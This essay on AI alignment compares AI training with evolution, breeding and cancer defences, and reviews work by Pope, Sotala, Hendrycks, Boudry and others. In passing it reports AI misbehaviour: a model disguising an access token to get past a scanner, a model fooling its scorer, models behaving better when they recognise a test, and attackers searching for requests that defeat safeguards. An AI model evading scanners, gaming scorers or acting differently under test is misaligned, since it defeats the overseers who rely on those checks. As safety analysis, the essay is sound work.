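The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that evolution did not train human values directly. Genes specify how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, and a person's values then form through experience. Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates (two a second) in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one small change to the mix of genes. Because so much learning happens outside the control of selection, it is unsurprising that people's values diverge from genetic fitness. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts the parameters that produce a model's behaviour.

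Pope also denies that contraception is a case of a trained system meeting new conditions. Modern people learned their values in modern surroundings, so he thinks ancient and modern humans are like two models trained on different data. He also points out that selection could not have favoured people who valued inclusive fitness, because none of our ancestors had the concept, and selection can't act on a trait that nobody has. He regards learning within a human lifetime as a better guide to AI, and there, a child who grows up loving dogs seldom becomes an adult who wants a world without them.

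The "sharp left turn" in Pope's title is Soares's name for a sudden jump in an AI's abilities that its good behaviour fails to keep up with. Human abilities did jump after culture began to accumulate, and Pope's explanation is that most animals' learning is lost when they die. If culture preserved even one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned, it would advance about 100,000 times as fast as the genes. AI training does not lose its learning this way, so he sees no reason to expect a jump from the same cause. He accepts that AI systems could speed up AI research, but expects most safety methods to keep working if they do.

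Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, argues instead that AI training resembles evolution more than human learning. Deep learning separates training from use, unlike human learning. A broadly capable model also needs roughly an Internet's worth of text, far more than any person reads. If its parameters stay fixed after training, a model is a single system that leaves the conditions that shaped it. Pope may therefore be right that contraception is a poor example of a system failing outside those conditions, even though AI systems do fail in this way. Pope now relies more on experimental results in machine learning than he did when he first compared the two analogies.

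### Do drives survive a change of conditions?

Kaj Sotala argued in 2023 that evolution suggests robust generalisation. He rejected the idea that selection had a single target. Selection can at one time favour bacteria that make a toxin and at another time favour bacteria that don't, and fitness only measures how strongly it favours each. If there was no constant target, we can't judge human desires by how far they have strayed from it. We can instead ask whether evolved drives still operate in modern conditions, and mostly they do. People still care about friendship, status, art and exploration, and readers of Homer have little trouble understanding what the characters want.

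The best reply is that an old drive can lead to completely new actions. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease. Curiosity and the fear of death eventually led people to develop vaccines, and less than two centuries after the first one, smallpox was gone. Sotala answers that people of any period would have welcomed this, so the drive generalised well.

But that depends on the drive. A taste for sugar once led people to ripe fruit, and it has survived unchanged into the age of soft drinks, where it no longer brings the same benefits. Sotala's evidence is reassuring about an AI that has learned to value the right things for their own sake, but less so about one that has learned a habit that was useful in training, such as persistence in the face of obstacles.

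### Is training more like breeding?

Other critics compare AI training with selective breeding, because developers decide what to reward. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that people bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would probably have both traits, at least within the current range of human behaviour. He thought this might not hold at much higher levels of ability.

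Boudry makes a similar comparison in *The Selfish Machine* (2025), where he summarises a paper he wrote with Simon Friederich in reply to Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that competition between companies and between armies will favour selfish and deceptive AIs. His concern is selection among many AIs in the world, which he contrasts with the worry that unreliable training will produce one dangerous model. Boudry accepts that AIs vary, that new ones inherit traits from old ones and that some do better than others, which is all that natural selection requires. But he points out that dogs meet the same conditions, and breeders have made most of them gentle. He thinks that only blind selection tends to produce selfishness, and that people still control which AIs get built and released.

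Boudry admits that domestication has limits. Dogs sometimes bite, and farm animals still struggle for their lives after thousands of years of breeding. He also agrees with Hendrycks that it would be dangerous to let very capable AIs compete without human control. He is optimistic about markets partly because passenger demand made aviation safer. But plane crashes are widely reported, whereas customers can't easily compare how two AI models would behave in a situation that hasn't come up yet.

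Breeding can also cause harm in traits that the breeder does not select. Breeders selected pugs for flat faces, and the dogs also have trouble breathing. In a closer case, breeders have selected laying hens to lay almost every day, and hens kept for three or four years often develop ovarian cancer. Deliberate selection has created a selection shadow here, because farmers usually slaughter the hens before that age and breeders therefore have little reason to select against the disease.

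Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI training leaves even more room for such surprises, because a huge number of possible models would pass the same tests. Critics answer that neural networks strongly tend to learn simple rules, so training is very unlikely to produce most of these models. This is a fair objection to an argument that only counts possible models, but a simple rule can still be the wrong one. For example, Tülu 3 learned to contradict statements about who invented something.

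### What changes with a cancer defence?

The argument from contraception depends on disputed claims about what evolution was optimising for and what people really value. A comparison with cancer defences does not, because these defences are safeguards whose failures researchers can count, for example by measuring mutations in a smoker's airways. Human values evolved only once, whereas cancer defences evolved under different conditions in many species, so researchers can compare them. They can also breed flies under conditions they choose.

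Pope's main objection also loses most of its force. Genes specify DNA repair enzymes fairly directly, so lungs do not learn repair from experience, and a smoker's enzymes are much the same as those of an ancestor who never smoked. The same system that evolved in one environment is now working in another, which is what Pope says contraception fails to show. Immune surveillance is a partial exception, because immune cells learn to some extent from what they encounter during a person's life.

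The disadvantage of using cancer defences is that they support a narrower conclusion. A failed defence lets harm through but does not pursue an aim of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about an AI that pursues the wrong aim with great skill. OpenAI's long-running model was closer to that description when it disguised an access token to get past a scanner. We cannot infer from cancer defences how common such behaviour will become, or whether it could lead to human extinction.

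### Foresight and human concepts

Training and selection weight failures in similar ways, but only developers can prepare for conditions that do not exist yet, which is a large advantage for AI safety. Selection could not have prepared human lungs for cigarettes before anyone smoked, whereas a developer who expects models to use a new kind of tool next year can write practice tasks for it now.

The advantage is limited because developers have to think of the situation first, and because the conditions in which people use models change very quickly. Our ancestors breathed much the same air for thousands of generations, while a model may get new tools within weeks of its release.

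Developers must also choose how to score the model, whereas natural selection acts directly on survival and reproduction, so a variant cannot spread just by appearing to prevent cancer. A model can earn a high score by fooling the scorer, as MacDiarmid and colleagues' model did. On this point, an AI's safety properties are at a disadvantage compared with cancer defences.

By the time safety training begins, a model has learned from human writing what people mean by theft, poison or permission. It can often recognise an unfamiliar request as harmful from its meaning, whereas p53 responds only to certain kinds of damage. This source of generality, which no cell has, should help safety properties carry over to new situations.

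However, a system can understand a concept without acting on it. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that nobody has to be drunk to predict what a drunk person will say, and that a system could likewise imitate friendliness without being friendly. Zhang and colleagues' models identified requests as harmful in their reasoning and answered them anyway, which shows that understanding doesn't always guide action, at least in small models.

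Human writing is also full of lying, threats and manipulation. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues that what people call misalignment is a normal feature of human dealings, which language models necessarily learn and reproduce. A model trained on human text will learn how people deceive each other, but "reproduce" is too strong if it means every finished assistant must behave that way. All the leading developers train on human text, yet Gray Swan measured enormously different reward hacking rates across their models, so later training evidently matters a great deal. On balance, inherited concepts favour AI safety, provided that training connects them to the model's behaviour.

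### Tests and attackers

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Laboratory experiments on cells do not have this problem, because cells cannot recognise a test, though the experiments may mislead for other reasons, such as an unrealistic dose.

This makes improvement hard to measure, because a new model can seem safer than the last one just by recognising more tests. More capable models will probably be better at recognising tests, so the error could grow as models improve. This difference counts against AI because it makes the models' safety harder to establish, though it doesn't necessarily make them less safe.

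People search for requests that get past a model's defences, whereas tobacco smoke does not adapt to get past a smoker's. Suppose one request in a million gets past the model's defences. Someone who sends ten ordinary requests a day has about a 0.4 per cent chance of sending such a request within a year. An attacker whose program tries a million variations has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one, and can then publish any that work for others to use. A situation's frequency in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will face it once someone has a reason to create it.

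Cancer defences do have some adversaries of this kind. The human papillomavirus makes a protein that causes cells to destroy their own p53, and tumours evolve ways to hide from the immune system. But a virus finds its methods through random mutation over many generations, whereas someone attacking an AI system can reason about what to try next. Developers can use the same search methods to find weaknesses before release, as Murray and colleagues did with their automated search, and can watch for attacks in progress. Even so, the attacker needs only one weakness and the developer has to find nearly all of them, so AI safeguards are less reliable against deliberate search than against chance alone.

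### One model, many copies

A cancer can usually kill only the person in whom it arises. People also differ in their genes and exposures, which is partly why most smokers never get lung cancer. Copies of an AI model have identical parameters, so a request that gets past the safety training of one copy will probably work on the others.

Suppose a million copies of a model start using a new tool, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious weakness in handling it. If the weaknesses were independent, about 1,000 copies would have one. If all the copies share their parameters, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that none has the weakness and a 0.1 per cent chance that all do. The expected number is 1,000 in both cases, but a hospital system or an electricity network might cope with 1,000 faulty agents and not with a million.

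Cancer can occasionally spread from one animal to another. Tasmanian devils catch a facial tumour from one another by biting, and since the 1990s it has killed most of the devils in many parts of Tasmania. The tumour cells don't display the molecules by which a devil's immune system would recognise them as foreign, so they can grow in one animal after another.

Shared parameters also make correction easier. Once the first failure reveals a weakness, a developer can remove it from every copy with one update, whereas nobody can give a whole population better DNA repair. This doesn't help if the first failure is a disaster, or if anyone can download the model's parameters and keep using the old version. Sharing parameters therefore makes ordinary failures less persistent in AI, although it also makes the worst case worse because every copy can fail in the same way.

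### Earlier comparisons of cancer with AI alignment

The most developed earlier comparison, in the April 2026 preprint *From Cancer to AI Alignment*, treats a misaligned AI as something like a cancer cell. Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin define misalignment through the economic idea of an externality, a cost one party imposes on another without agreement. They argue that standard economics cannot define an externality. Suppose Alice's noisy parties are worth $10 to her and cost her neighbour Bob $20 in lost sleep. If both are perfectly rational, Bob pays her $15 to stop, and each is $5 better off. If the values are reversed, Bob puts up with the noise because paying her to stop would cost him more than the lost sleep. In both cases Bob has in some sense chosen the outcome, so there is no externality.

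Lyons and colleagues solve this by limiting what an agent can choose. They give each agent a "cognitive light cone", the size of the largest goal it can pursue. An externality is an event that matters to an agent's goals but lies outside this limit. In their account of cancer, healthy cells share electrical signals that keep them working on the structure of the whole body. A cell that loses the connection returns to its own smaller goals, such as dividing, and treats the rest of the body as its surroundings. Prices connect people in an economy in much the same way.

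They conclude that alignment is a property of whole systems and that it is meaningless to call a single AI aligned. As a remedy, they propose markets modelled on an idea from monetary policy. Under that idea, a central bank adjusts its actions until the price of a contract on future national income matches the bank's target. A similar market might induce AIs to reveal what people would need to do to keep AI behaviour acceptable.

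The preprint contains no experiments on AI and does not discuss how selection weakens with age or what happens outside a training distribution. Its electrical theory of cancer is not the standard one, although Lyons and colleagues cite experiments in which electrical interventions prevented or reversed tumours. The market proposal is the weakest part, because a capable AI might profit by manipulating the outcome it had bet on.

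Lyons and colleagues liken an AI to a cell and society to the body. In a comparison with cancer defences, a model instead corresponds to a whole animal, and its safety properties correspond to the defences inside it. Both comparisons could be useful, since a model might have reliable safeguards and still do harm as part of a larger system.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) supports a more modest version of the claim about systems. It argues that aligning individual models does not guarantee good behaviour in a group, and cites work in which changing the order of interacting agents substantially changed their collective decisions, even though the models and prompts stayed the same. Tests of single models are therefore insufficient, but still useful. Pan and colleagues, for example, learned a good deal about Llama 3.1 by giving one model the same requests in two settings.

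Other writers have used cancer for different purposes. Lyons and colleagues credit Michael Timothy Bennett with earlier papers that link the electrical theory of cancer to alignment. *Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence* (2025) treats cancer as a source of ideas for engineers rather than a warning about AI. *Cancer as a multi agent alignment failure*, a forum post, proposes, without data, that cancer cells are agents that follow a local reward after losing their link to the body's overall reward.

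The Harvard Gazette's *Harvard talk envisions path to containing cancer* (2018) reports that Athena Aktipis called the body's cancer defences a "multilayer system of cellular cheater detection". She was speaking only about cancer, but the description also suits AI safety well. Layers help most when they fail independently. If three independent checks each miss one dangerous cell in 100, only one in a million gets past all three. If a single mutation disables two of the checks, as the loss of *TP53* can disable both cell-cycle arrest and cell suicide, a cell with that mutation has a one in 100 chance of getting past the remaining check. The same arithmetic applies when a developer uses one copy of a model to check another copy's actions, because both may fail in the same way.

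The forum post *Thought cancer in autonomous swarms* comes closest to combining old age with new exposures. It says that very long runs and unfamiliar input, among other things, could turn some agents in a swarm against the swarm's purpose, and it predicts that harmful "cancer" will probably appear in any such system eventually. The post offers no evidence, and the prediction is not very informative, because any constant chance of failure eventually leads to a failure. The failure rate matters much more. If each agent failed once in a million hours on average, 1,000 agents running continuously would have their first failure after about six weeks. At one failure in a billion hours, it would take more than a century.
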